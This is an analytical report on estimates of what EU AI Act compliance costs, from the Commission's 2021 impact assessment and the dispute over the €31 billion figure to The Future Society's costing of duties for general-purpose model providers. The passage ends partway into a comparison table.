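The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) converts these figures into percentages of investment in high-risk AI, up to 4–5% for compliance and another 2–5% for verification. Dividing €6,000 to €7,000 by €170,000 gives 3.5% to 4.1%, so the Commission rounded up. The summary also states that companies whose systems are not high-risk would have no costs, but a company would still have to read the list of high-risk uses, and perhaps ask a lawyer, to know that the rules do not apply to it.

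The Commission called its estimate a theoretical maximum because it assumes that companies have to take measures to meet every requirement. But a higher wage, legal fees or a new quality management system would each push the cost above the estimate.

### The quality management system

The Commission left the study's largest cost out of its headline figure. The estimate comes mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at the electronics company Philips. Cobbaert described a company with 100 employees that brings one medical device to market. When Renda and colleagues presented these estimates to the workshop, six of the 11 respondents found them the most realistic.

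For a company that has no quality management system, the one-off costs are:

- €80,100 to €160,100 to set up the system
- €1,600 to train 100 employees for half an hour each
- €32,550 to €65,100 for a notified body to audit the system, which is 21 to 42 days at €1,550 a day
- €30,000 to set up an information security system, and €32,550 to audit it
- €3,200 to prepare documentation for the auditors
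- €10,000 to €30,000 to document the first product, and €3,000 to €7,500 for a notified body to review it

These add up to €193,000 to €330,050. The company would then pay €71,400 a year, made up of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee to maintain the system.

A company that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get its first product assessed. The study's table swaps the headings for companies with and without an existing system, so a reader could quote the higher cost for the better-prepared company. The table also lists €71,400 a year for both, even though the authors write that a company with an existing system would employ someone to maintain it anyway. By that reasoning, its extra cost is only the €9,000 audit.

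The European Commission left out the set-up cost for two reasons. Companies whose products already need outside assessment have a quality management system in place. The Commission presumed that companies selling remote biometric identification have one too, because no customer would risk its reputation on such a controversial product without proper quality control. The Commission put the cost of auditing the system at €1,000 to €2,000 a day but did not estimate the number of days. If the audit took the 21 to 42 days given in the study, it would cost €21,000 to €84,000.

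The Commission's reasons are convincing for a manufacturer of medical devices, but they don't cover a startup that sells recruitment software. Such a startup checks its own product, yet still needs a quality management system under the Act. Renda and colleagues warned that many firms in lightly regulated industries might have to make this investment for the first time, which could keep some of them out of the market.

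The €330,050 figure is too high for that startup, though, because it includes outside audits the startup does not need. Without the audits and the notified body's review, the one-off cost is €124,900 to €224,900 for a company with 100 employees. It would be lower still without the information security system, which is not one of the five requirements, although the authors expected it to become best practice.

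The cost also depends on company size, because the authors assumed that about half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed and the rest rise with the number of employees. With all the costs they list included, a company with no existing system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year if it had 100 employees, and about €216,000 to €319,000 if it had 50. The same formula gives roughly €177,000 to €252,000 for a company with 10 employees, or about €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the company with 100.

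A company can use the same quality management system for many products, so the cost per product depends on how many products it sells. Setting up and auditing the quality management system costs €180,000 to €292,550, excluding the two costs for the first product. Spread over ten products, that is €18,000 to €29,255 each. For a company with only one product, the full amount is more than the €170,000 it cost to develop the product.

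In its argument about small firms, the Commission wrote that most fixed compliance costs recur with every new application, so large companies gain little from having more products. That is true of the costs it counted, but the cost of a quality management system does not recur with each application. Including it would have shown a clear advantage for large companies.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion

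The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's draft impact assessments, raised the problem of costs twice. It discussed the first draft on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion, partly because the draft did not clearly show the size of the costs for the systems the law would regulate. The Board could not tell whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

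The Commission revised the draft and received a positive opinion in March 2021. But the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) still criticized the draft for not justifying its cost levels or giving their sources. The Board asked the Commission to explain its method and discuss in detail where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study, but let the proposal go ahead in the meantime.

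The Board's opinion reproduces the draft's cost table, so the draft can be compared with the final version. The main figures are the same in both: €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance, €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The European Commission did improve the explanation. The published assessment names the study as its source, lists the cost of all five requirements and explains why robustness and human oversight are separate, so readers can trace most of the differences.

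The published assessment is inconsistent about small firms. In one passage, the Commission concludes that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs". A page later, it accepts that support measures would not fully offset the costs, and that some small firms may stay out of certain markets, depending on the competition and the technology. The second statement fits the evidence better.

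### What other assumptions do to the estimate

The cost of complying with the same law for the same €170,000 system can vary widely between companies. A company that already has a quality management system, tests its products thoroughly and checks its own conformity might pay close to the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000. A company with 100 employees and none of this in place could pay roughly €200,000 to €300,000 in its first year. That range adds the undiscounted €10,780 for data, documentation and information, the €124,900 to €224,900 given above and €62,400 for a full-time employee, though some of the documentation costs may overlap. Neither company is unusual, so an average of their costs would be a poor estimate for both.

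How large the cost looks also depends on what it is compared with. The European Commission compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 with the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized firm. That average is €174,000, so the cost is about 4% of it. For firms with fewer than ten employees, the average is €69,000 and the share is 9% to 10%. An opponent could instead compare the study's highest first-year cost, €401,450, with profit. For a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin, that is 40% of a year's profit. Quoting only the 40% would treat a start-up cost as an annual one, since the cost would fall to €71,400, or 7% of profit, in later years.

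The Commission also compared its estimate with the cost of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It cited a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year. The GDPR figure covers a whole company and the AI Act figure covers one product, so the comparison can make the AI Act look too cheap. The Commission acknowledged that the two were not strictly comparable.

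Another objection is that the assessment ignores indirect costs. Annexes to a UK government analysis of AI regulation make this point about the supporting study, calling compliance cost an important first step that cannot show whether companies pass the cost on to consumers or whether small firms suffer more than large ones.

Renda and colleagues limited their estimate to direct costs and named delayed market entry as a major cost they had not priced. Delay can cost more than the assessment itself. A French security certification they used as a benchmark takes around three months. If an AI assessment took as long, and the product would have brought in €20,000 a month, the company would have to wait for €60,000 in revenue, more than twice the study's estimate for the assessment.

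Indirect effects can also offset the law's costs. The Commission expected more trust in AI and greater legal certainty to increase demand, but it could not put a figure on either. It also thought that without an EU law, member states would probably pass their own, which could leave companies selling across Europe facing several sets of rules. Its estimate leaves this out, so in effect it compares the AI Act with having no law at all. If the realistic alternative is 27 national laws, the Act's incremental cost is lower than the Commission's figure and could even be negative.

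### No estimate for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the five requirements do not include testing a model for dangerous capabilities or protecting it against theft, and the study does not estimate the hours either would take.

Applying the Commission's percentages to a frontier model would also be a mistake. The 4–5% comes from about 237 hours of staff time and part of a data officer's salary, on a system that costs €170,000 to develop. For a €100 million training run, the same percentages would give a compliance cost of €4 million to €5 million. But much of the €100 million would pay for computing power, and there is no reason to expect the hours of compliance work to grow in proportion to spending on computing power.

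## Scaling from one system to a whole economy: the dispute over €31 billion

To turn the cost of one AI system into a cost for the whole EU, an analyst has to multiply it by the number of systems. In 2021 nobody had counted them, so Renda and colleagues worked the number out from market forecasts. They divided the EU's forecast spending on AI by €170,000, the price of their reference system. They then multiplied the result by €29,277, their cost of meeting all five requirements for one system. For 2025 the calculation is:

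€66.3 billion ÷ €170,000 = about 390,000 systems

390,000 × €29,277 = about €11.4 billion

This is the same as taking 17.22% of forecast spending, because €29,277 is 17.22% of €170,000. The often-quoted 17% figure comes from this ratio.

Regulating every AI system in the EU would cost €11.4 billion if companies did none of the required work already. But the Commission proposed regulating only high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk and subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway, which left €347 million to €726 million for 2025.

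The Commission made a similar calculation with its own lower cost per system, 4–5% of the price. On €65 billion of investment, that comes to about €3 billion for all AI. It assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million.

### How the Center for Data Innovation reached its figure

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far higher estimate. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that the news site Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the full report, Benjamin Mueller estimated that compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years.

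CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a rebuttal that the think tank behind the supporting study published that September, suggests how he did it. He had probably multiplied the 17% by the study's higher forecast of AI investment. The numbers fit:

| Year | Forecast AI investment in the EU | 17% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €15.5 billion | €2.6 billion |
| 2022 | €22.2 billion | €3.8 billion |
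| 2023 | €32.0 billion | €5.4 billion |
| 2024 | €46.0 billion | €7.8 billion |
| 2025 | €66.3 billion | €11.3 billion |
| Total | €182.0 billion | €30.9 billion |

The annual figure fits slightly less well. If €10.9 billion is 17% of investment, then investment is about €64 billion, 3% below the 2025 forecast. The gap is unexplained but too small to matter here. Both of Mueller's figures hold only if the law regulates all AI investment in the EU.

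Mueller attributed the 17% to the Commission's impact assessment, but CEPS pointed out that it comes from the supporting study. The Commission's own 4–5% would have given a much lower figure, about €3 billion for 2025, even with every AI system included. An EU official who criticized Mueller's report also confused the documents. According to Tech Monitor, the official said that the Commission had requested the supporting study from the European Investment Bank.

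### Which assumption drives the result

CEPS's main objections were that the Act's main compliance costs apply only to high-risk systems and that, even for those, the full 17% applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. The EU official told Tech Monitor much the same, adding that Mueller should have multiplied the percentage by investment in high-risk AI rather than by all AI investment.

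Mueller replied that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed to the rules. He had added up the value of the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses, including education, health, finance and IT. But the Act treats only certain uses within those sectors as high-risk. CEPS noted that in education these are systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. A university that uses AI to schedule its lectures has no high-risk duties for that system.

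Even if 35% of AI were high-risk, the reply would not justify the €31 billion estimate, because the calculation assumed 100%. The table below starts from Mueller's totals and changes only the high-risk share and the amount of work that companies already do.

| High-risk share of AI | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2025 if companies already do half the work | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.5 billion | €0.3 billion | €1.6 billion |
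| 10% | €1.1 billion | €0.5 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 15% | €1.6 billion | €0.8 billion | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | €3.8 billion | €1.9 billion | €10.9 billion |
| 100% | €10.9 billion | €5.5 billion | €31 billion |

The high-risk share affects the cost most. Raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies the cost by ten, while assuming that companies start from nothing rather than halfway to compliance doubles it. With a 10% share, the Commission's method gives about €0.3 billion for 2025. Mueller's €10.9 billion is about 36 times that. The share accounts for a factor of ten and the cost per system for about 3.6.

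CEPS and the Commission were therefore right about the main point. On the study's assumptions, €31 billion is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a law that applies the high-risk requirements to every AI system, an option the Commission had considered and rejected.

### Where Mueller had a point

#### The high-risk share

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Mueller correctly said that the debate rested on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk, and that nobody knew this fraction. He called the 10% figure arbitrary. CEPS accepted that researchers could challenge it, and Renda and colleagues had themselves written that the actual proportion was unknown and would depend on how "high-risk" was defined.

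CEPS defended the 10% as consistent with the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. That is weak support, because the Commission had not counted any systems either. It reasoned that high-risk uses were meant to be exceptional, so they should make up only a small part of the total. The range is also wide, since moving from 5% to 15% would triple the estimated cost.

Mueller expected the share to grow, since the definitions were vague and regulators could add uses to the high-risk list. In December, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) went further, arguing in *More Than Meets The AI* that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. A broad definition raises the cost only where someone uses the software for a high-risk purpose. For example, a simple formula might come under the rules if a bank used it to score loan applicants, but would not if a warehouse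 used it.

The share could also shrink. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI altogether to save money. That would lower the total compliance cost, but the abandoned products would be an indirect cost. A low total can therefore mean either that a law is cheap to comply with or that it has driven companies out of the market.

#### The quality management system

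Mueller also said his figure took into account the cost of a quality management system. This is true of another number in his report, the cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. It can't be true of the €31 billion if CEPS reconstructed the calculation correctly, because the 17% covers only the five requirements, and multiplying it by forecast investment already gives the full amount.

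Still, he was right that the cost is real and that the official totals left it out. Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system, but that argument does not cover startups in lightly regulated industries.

Renda and colleagues left the cost of a quality management system out of their economy-wide total too. They assumed that every high-risk system would instead go through an outside examination of the product itself, at an average of about €18,700 each. For 39,000 high-risk systems in 2025, this came to €727 million, which doubled their upper estimate to about €1.5 billion. The €727 million is probably too high, because most providers would check their own systems under the Commission's proposal. But providers without a quality management system would have to build one, and the total doesn't include that cost.

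How much that would add depends on how many such companies there are. If 5,000 companies each needed a new system, they would spend a one-off €0.6 billion to €1.1 billion, plus €312 million a year for one employee at each company to maintain it. This assumes a one-off cost of €124,900 to €224,900 per company, the figure for a company of 100 employees that checks its own product. The extra spending could double the €1.1 billion in the table for a 10% share, but the total would still be far below €31 billion.

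The €400,000 was also too high for the company Mueller described. CEPS thought he had added the study's €330,000 for setting up a system to its €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Those figures are for a company with 100 employees, while Mueller's small business had up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a company with 50 employees, the study's highest first-year estimate is €319,000. The EU official made the same objection, but also called a company that has to start from scratch a "truly exceptional case", which goes too far for the reason given above.

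#### Work that companies already do

Mueller responded to the argument that companies test their products for accuracy and robustness anyway by asking why the Commission needed a law if it believed that. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will.

A law can be cheap for some companies and still make others safer. A careful company already does the required work, so the law costs it little and changes little. Most of the benefit comes from careless companies, which have to change what they do and pay more to comply. Supporters of a law therefore can't use a careful company to show that a requirement is cheap and then credit the law with making that same company safer.

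#### The fall in investment

Mueller also predicted that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Lost investment is an indirect cost, so it would come on top of the €31 billion. But the two predictions aren't quite consistent. If investment were 20% lower throughout the five years, there would be fewer systems to regulate, and 17% of the remaining investment would be about €25 billion.

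The predicted 20% fall in investment depends on the same assumption about the high-risk share. Adding 17% to the cost of every AI system might well deter a lot of investment. But if only 10% of AI carries the extra cost, the average increase across all AI is 1.7%, which makes a 20% fall hard to explain. High-risk AI could still lose a large part of its investment, though some of that would probably move to other kinds of AI.

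Tech Monitor reported €10.9 billion as the investment lost over the five years, but in Mueller's press release that figure is the annual compliance cost in 2025.

### The forecast that both sides used

Neither CEPS nor the Commission objected to the investment forecast, which they had used themselves, but it affects the total almost as much as the cost per system does. Renda and colleagues had two market research forecasts of EU spending in 2025, €66.3 billion from Grand View Research (2020) and €31.7 billion from Allied Market Research (2018). With the lower forecast, Mueller's method gives €13.4 billion over five years instead of €31 billion.

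The paper treated the higher forecast as more likely because it was newer and took account of the shift to digital tools during the pandemic. It kept the lower one in case that shift turned out to be a bubble. Both forecasts were global, so the paper assumed that the EU accounted for a constant 22%, based on its share of the AI software market. It had figures for only two years from each company, and filled in the years between by assuming steady exponential growth. In the higher forecast, that means growth of about 44% a year, which is why more than a third of the €31 billion falls in 2025.

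A market forecast is also an odd way to count AI systems. If the forecast includes hardware, a €1 million order for servers counts as almost six new systems. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* warns that published investment figures often mix different scopes, with some covering only research and development, and that many have not been independently verified. The OECD describes the method behind its own EU figures as experimental.

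Leaving out recurring costs for systems bought in earlier years also makes the totals too low. Renda and colleagues counted each system only in the year of purchase, but their €29,277 includes €12,800 a year for part of data staff's time, which older systems would still need. On the higher forecast, companies would have bought about 680,000 systems from 2021 to 2024. If 10% were high-risk and all of those were still in use in 2025, they would add about €870 million to that year's cost. Mueller's total omits the same costs. He could have made a better case for a higher number by including them than by counting systems that the law did not regulate.

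The forecast period was wrong as well. Mueller counted costs from 2021, when the law was only a proposal, and Renda and colleagues assumed it would take effect in 2022. According to the European Commission, the high-risk requirements were not due to start until August 2026, so no company had to meet them during the five years. Some companies will have spent money preparing, but neither estimate covers that spending.

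### How the figures spread

The 17% figure soon appeared without its conditions. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, reported in a headline that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment, without mentioning high-risk systems or the work that companies already do.

Many readers saw the €31 billion figure in dollars. ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), a news story published the day after the report, names the Center and gives the five-year period, but its headline does neither. Someone who read only the headline might also take $36 billion and €31 billion for separate estimates.

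Soon afterwards, the academics Haataja and Bryson took a more careful approach in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They commented on the Center's report but concentrated on the cost to a single enterprise and left the macroeconomic question for later, which avoided the two weakest inputs, the investment forecast and the high-risk share.

The €31 billion figure was still in use after CEPS's rebuttal. In March 2026 it appeared in the title of an opinion article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), which argued for delaying the high-risk rules. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. Her article never mentions the figure after the title, so a reader can't tell where it comes from or that it covers a five-year period that had already ended.

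In the article, Bonefeld-Dahl puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, citing a 2025 DIGITALEUROPE brief. At that rate, the total would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion. The article does not explain how DIGITALEUROPE calculated its figure. Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for high-risk systems in 2025 is also €3.3 billion, but for the whole world. Their figure for the EU is €0.7 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but if DIGITALEUROPE took its number from the study, it overstated the EU's cost more than fourfold.

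Like Mueller, Bonefeld-Dahl writes that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small company's profits. Citing the 2021 study, she says initial costs for a company with 50 workers start at €320,000. In that study, about €319,000 is the top of the range for a company of this size, and it already includes the first year's running costs.

Statistics websites have also kept repeating the figures. Elad (2026), in *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026*, gives €29,277 as the annual cost per AI system, without explaining that the figure dates from 2021 and is for a company that does none of the required work already. Elad also writes, without giving a source, that around 35% of companies' AI systems in the EU are high-risk. This matches Mueller's 35%, which was a share of the economy, not of AI systems. On the same page, Elad expects about 85% of AI systems to be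 minimal-risk, which leaves at most about 15% for the high-risk tier.

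## Estimating the cost for providers of general-purpose models

The dispute over the €31 billion figure was about high-risk systems. The AI Act's duties for companies such as OpenAI and Google that train general-purpose models were added later, so neither Mueller nor the Commission estimated their cost in 2021.

### How the rules entered the Act

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, suppliers of pre-trained models would only have had to cooperate with the companies that built high-risk systems on them. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind at the time, such as image classifiers.

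The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, took up the question first. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* traces the idea of treating general-purpose AI separately to the Slovenian presidency in November 2021, although Kutterer notes that the Slovenian text excluded such AI. The French presidency then proposed applying some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems used in high-risk settings. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That version left the details for later, and a provider could have avoided the duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms.

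The European Parliament went further in its June 2023 position, where Article 28b placed binding duties on the provider of every "foundation model", then the usual term for a general-purpose model. In December 2023, negotiators from the three institutions replaced Article 28b with the two-tier system now in the Act. They had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP for the top tier and settled on 10^25.

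No EU institution appears to have published an estimate of what these rules would cost providers. One reason may be haste. In *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Silicon Continent criticizes lawmakers for adding the new section to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process. But Parliament can commission its own cost studies, as it did for a proposed directive on AI liability. That study, from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI.

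The Commission had another opportunity to estimate these costs in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still takes its costs for high-risk systems from the 2021 assessment, and its table of savings has no line for the duties of model providers. The table's only line on general-purpose models is for public authorities, which would save an estimated €3.7 million a year in staff costs if supervision of certain systems built on these models moved from national authorities to the AI Office.

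The Commission could have made a rough estimate even without an earlier assessment to draw on. It did so for the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which lawmakers had also added and the 2021 assessment didn't cover either. It assumed a cost of up to €1,000 at each of 222,750 companies and arrived at €222.75 million a year. The Commission wanted to relieve companies of this duty, so it had a reason to show how much they would save. That reason didn't apply to the main duties of model providers, which it wasn't proposing to remove. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates behind the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

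### The Future Society's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published shortly before the final negotiations. It priced Article 28b, the strictest version under discussion, to get an upper bound on the cost of whatever the negotiators agreed. It estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model.

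The estimate covers only costs that The Future Society thought the law would add to existing practice. It is based on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organizations, and compliance costs in other industries. The estimate for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has three parts.

**Internal evaluation costs €362,500.** The developer adds five people for three months to the team that already tests its models. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement from Anthropic:

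(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €425,000) ÷ 4 = €362,500

**External evaluation costs €101,162.** An outside evaluator provides ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, or about €27,600, and charges a flat fee of €30,000 for its other costs. The developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees for a month to help, which costs about €34,400. This brings the cost of one evaluation to about €92,000. The Future Society expected 10% of models to fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied that cost by 1.1.

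**Documentation and quality management cost €360,000.** Technical documentation accounts for €30,000 and a quality management system for €330,000. Both figures come from the 2021 work on high-risk systems.

The first two parts grow with training compute. Internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase, so three months become four at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 at 10^26. The chance of failing the first external evaluation rises to 50% at 10^25 and 90% at 10^26. At 10^26, each external evaluation also takes three months instead of one. The third part stays the same.

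| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,028,439 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €456.5 million | €1.99 billion |
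| Published share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

Dividing the first total by the investment doesn't quite give the published figure:

€823,662 ÷ €60,683,754 = 1.36%

The published 1.34% appears only if the compliance cost is also part of the denominator:

€823,662 ÷ (€60,683,754 + €823,662) = 1.34%

The Future Society does not explain this step, but its percentages for internal and external evaluation also fit only this method. The two methods give nearly the same percentage when compliance is cheap, but the gap widens as compliance costs rise. If compliance cost as much as the investment, one method would give 100% and the other 50%.

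Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the compliance cost falls from 1.34% to 0.07% of the investment, almost entirely because the investment grows nearly 33-fold. The compliance cost itself rises by 72%.

### Investment or cost

The Future Society based its investment figures on GPT-4. It assumed that OpenAI needed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million in total. It added €124 million for other hardware, mostly networking, and €1.9 million for energy. For staff, it took half of OpenAI's reported 2022 staff costs, or €41.4 million. For larger and smaller models, it scaled the hardware and energy costs with training compute but left the staff cost unchanged.

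The investment figure counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can also use them to train and run other models. The Future Society argued that capital is the limiting factor for developers, because cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out for frontier training. Investment is therefore a sensible denominator for judging whether compliance would stop a developer from raising the money it needs, but a poor one for estimating how much compliance adds to the cost of a model.

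The cost of a training run covers only the computing power it uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts this cost at $41 million for GPT-4, based on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. At the exchange rate The Future Society used, that is about €37.7 million, less than a tenth of its investment figure.

| Denominator for GPT-4 | Amount | Compliance cost of €1.03 million as a share |
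|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's investment figure | €456.5 million | 0.2% |
| The same, with four models sharing the hardware | €146.5 million | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI's training run plus The Future Society's staff cost | €79.1 million | 1.3% |
| Epoch AI's training run alone | €37.7 million | 2.7% |

The third row is probably closest to what most people mean by the cost of developing a model, though it omits failed experiments and smaller test runs. The compliance cost is unchanged, but its share in this row is about six times the published share.

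The numerator has a similar problem. A developer needs only one quality management system, but The Future Society counted the system's full €330,000 cost against each model. If four models shared the system, the compliance cost for GPT-4 would fall by about a quarter, to €781,000. That offsets only a small part of the effect of sharing the hardware.

The fixed staff cost matters most for small models. At 10^24 FLOP, it makes up 68% of the investment, so the 1.34% figure applies to a company with OpenAI's payroll that trains a model with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. If the staff cost were a tenth as large, the investment would be €23.4 million and compliance would cost about 3.5% of it.

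Two days after the political deal on the AI Act, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina, restated The Future Society's estimate as roughly 1% of "total development costs" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). Hacker argued that every developer could afford this, including the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But The Future Society had calculated a share of investment, not of development costs, and neither company was among the six providers it listed at this level.

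For a small developer that rents its computing power, compliance could take a much higher share of development costs. Suppose it trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and spends €4.1 million on staff. Scaling down Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 gives about €1.8 million for the training run, so development costs €5.9 million in total. The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost would be 14% of that. The Future Society also noted that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times European ones. Adjusting for that lowers the share to between 9% and 11%, still far more than 1%.

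### What the estimate leaves out

The Future Society called its assumptions conservative, meaning they were more likely to overstate the cost than understate it. That is fair for the salaries but less so for the range of work, because the estimate covers testing and paperwork and leaves out most of what a developer might have to do as a result.

The Future Society assigned no cost to making a model safer because it reasoned that developers already fine-tune their models to filter harmful speech. That is reasonable for a careful developer, but Article 28b required providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, which goes well beyond harmful speech. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects the law's real burden to come from such substantive demands rather than from reporting.

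The gap is clearest for failed evaluations. At 10^26 FLOP, The Future Society expected nine in ten models to fail their first evaluation. It included the cost of a second evaluation but not the cost of fixing whatever had caused the failure. Retraining or further safety work could easily cost more than the evaluation.

Delay is an indirect cost, so the estimate rightly leaves it out, but it could be larger than everything in the table. If a €1.99 billion investment earned nothing for an extra month and the cost of capital was 10% a year, the developer would lose €16.6 million, almost 12 times the estimated compliance cost. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the chips for other work in the meantime, and zero if the evaluations ran alongside work that was delaying the release anyway.

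The estimate also omits cybersecurity, which could be expensive. Article 28b required an appropriate level of it. Ten security specialists at €425,000 each per year would cost €4.25 million, three times the total for a 10^26 model. Only part of that cost would result from the requirement, because a developer already has a commercial reason to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of euros.

The cost of complying with the copyright rules depends on how regulators interpret them. Article 28b required a summary of the copyrighted training data, and the final Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of all training content. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) points out that the datasets are too large for a developer to list every copyrighted work. Hacker warned that an itemized summary would be prohibitively expensive. The Future Society did not estimate the cost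 of either a short summary or a long one.

The estimate excludes fees for outside lawyers, whom some developers will also need, although three of the five extra staff are in operations and legal roles. It also excludes the cost of checking data sources, measuring energy use and registering in an EU database, all of which Article 28b required. Most of these seem cheap compared with safety work or delay.

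The tasks that the estimate does price may also cost more than the figures used. Ten days of outside expert work is very little for testing a frontier model. For a 10^26 model, having ten experts each work 60 days would raise the fee per evaluation from $90,000 to $1.8 million. With the expected number of repeats, the total compliance cost would triple to about €4.4 million, which would still be only 0.2% of the €1.99 billion investment. The estimate also has no separate line for the computing power needed to run the tests.

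The quality management figure is for a company with 100 employees. Extending Renda and colleagues' formula to a developer with 1,000 employees gives roughly €1.9 million in the first year, at the top of the range. On the other hand, the €330,000 already includes documentation for a first product, so The Future Society may have counted up to €30,000 twice.

The Future Society was also campaigning on the issue. In the same document, it recommends stricter binding rules than those under negotiation, starting at 10^24 FLOP, and describes the costs as negligible. Its advocacy is a reason to check the numbers, just as an industry group's interests are a reason to check an industry study. The Future Society printed nearly all its inputs, so readers can rebuild the totals to the euro and test how changing an input affects them.

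### If compliance cost ten times as much

Given how much is missing, the true cost could plausibly be several times higher. The table multiplies every compliance cost by ten and leaves the investment unchanged.

| Training compute | Compliance cost × 10 | Share of investment | Share with compliance cost in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €8.2 million | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €9.8 million | 4.2% | 4.0% |
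| 10^26 FLOP | €14.1 million | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The conclusion that compliance is cheap would hold for the largest models even if The Future Society's cost estimate were ten times too low, but it would not hold for the smallest. Compliance would reach 5% of investment at 70 times the estimated cost for a 10^26 FLOP model, but at less than four times the estimated cost for a 10^24 FLOP model. The Future Society used the estimate to support its recommendation that strict rules start at 10^24 FLOP, where the conclusion has the least margin for error.

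The investment figures date from 2023, when nobody had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by The Future Society's count. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme at the 2026 frontier. It does not narrow this down, so $200 million to $900 million is a reasonable reading. The Future Society's cost for a 10^26 model is about $1.5 million, which gives:

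$1.5 million ÷ $900 million = 0.2%

$1.5 million ÷ $200 million = 0.8%

If compliance cost ten times as much, the range would be 2% to 8%. These shares are higher than the published 0.07%, even though the models are newer, because a training programme costs less than the hardware bought for it.

The share should fall again if training keeps getting more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Projections for late 2027 are $1 billion to $3 billion per model, which would make $1.5 million 0.05% to 0.15% of the cost. But compliance costs could grow too, since more capable models need more testing.

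For companies behind the frontier, however, training costs are falling. The same paper estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023, such as GPT-4, could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. If a company reproduced GPT-4 for $5 million and its compliance cost were still about $1.1 million, compliance would be 22% of the training cost. But the company might also need less compute than OpenAI did, and a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would normally not face the strictest rules.

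### From Article 28b to the final Act

In the final Act, Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The table compares these with Article 28b and shows which duties The Future Society estimated the cost of.

| Duty | Article 28b | Final Act | Priced in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
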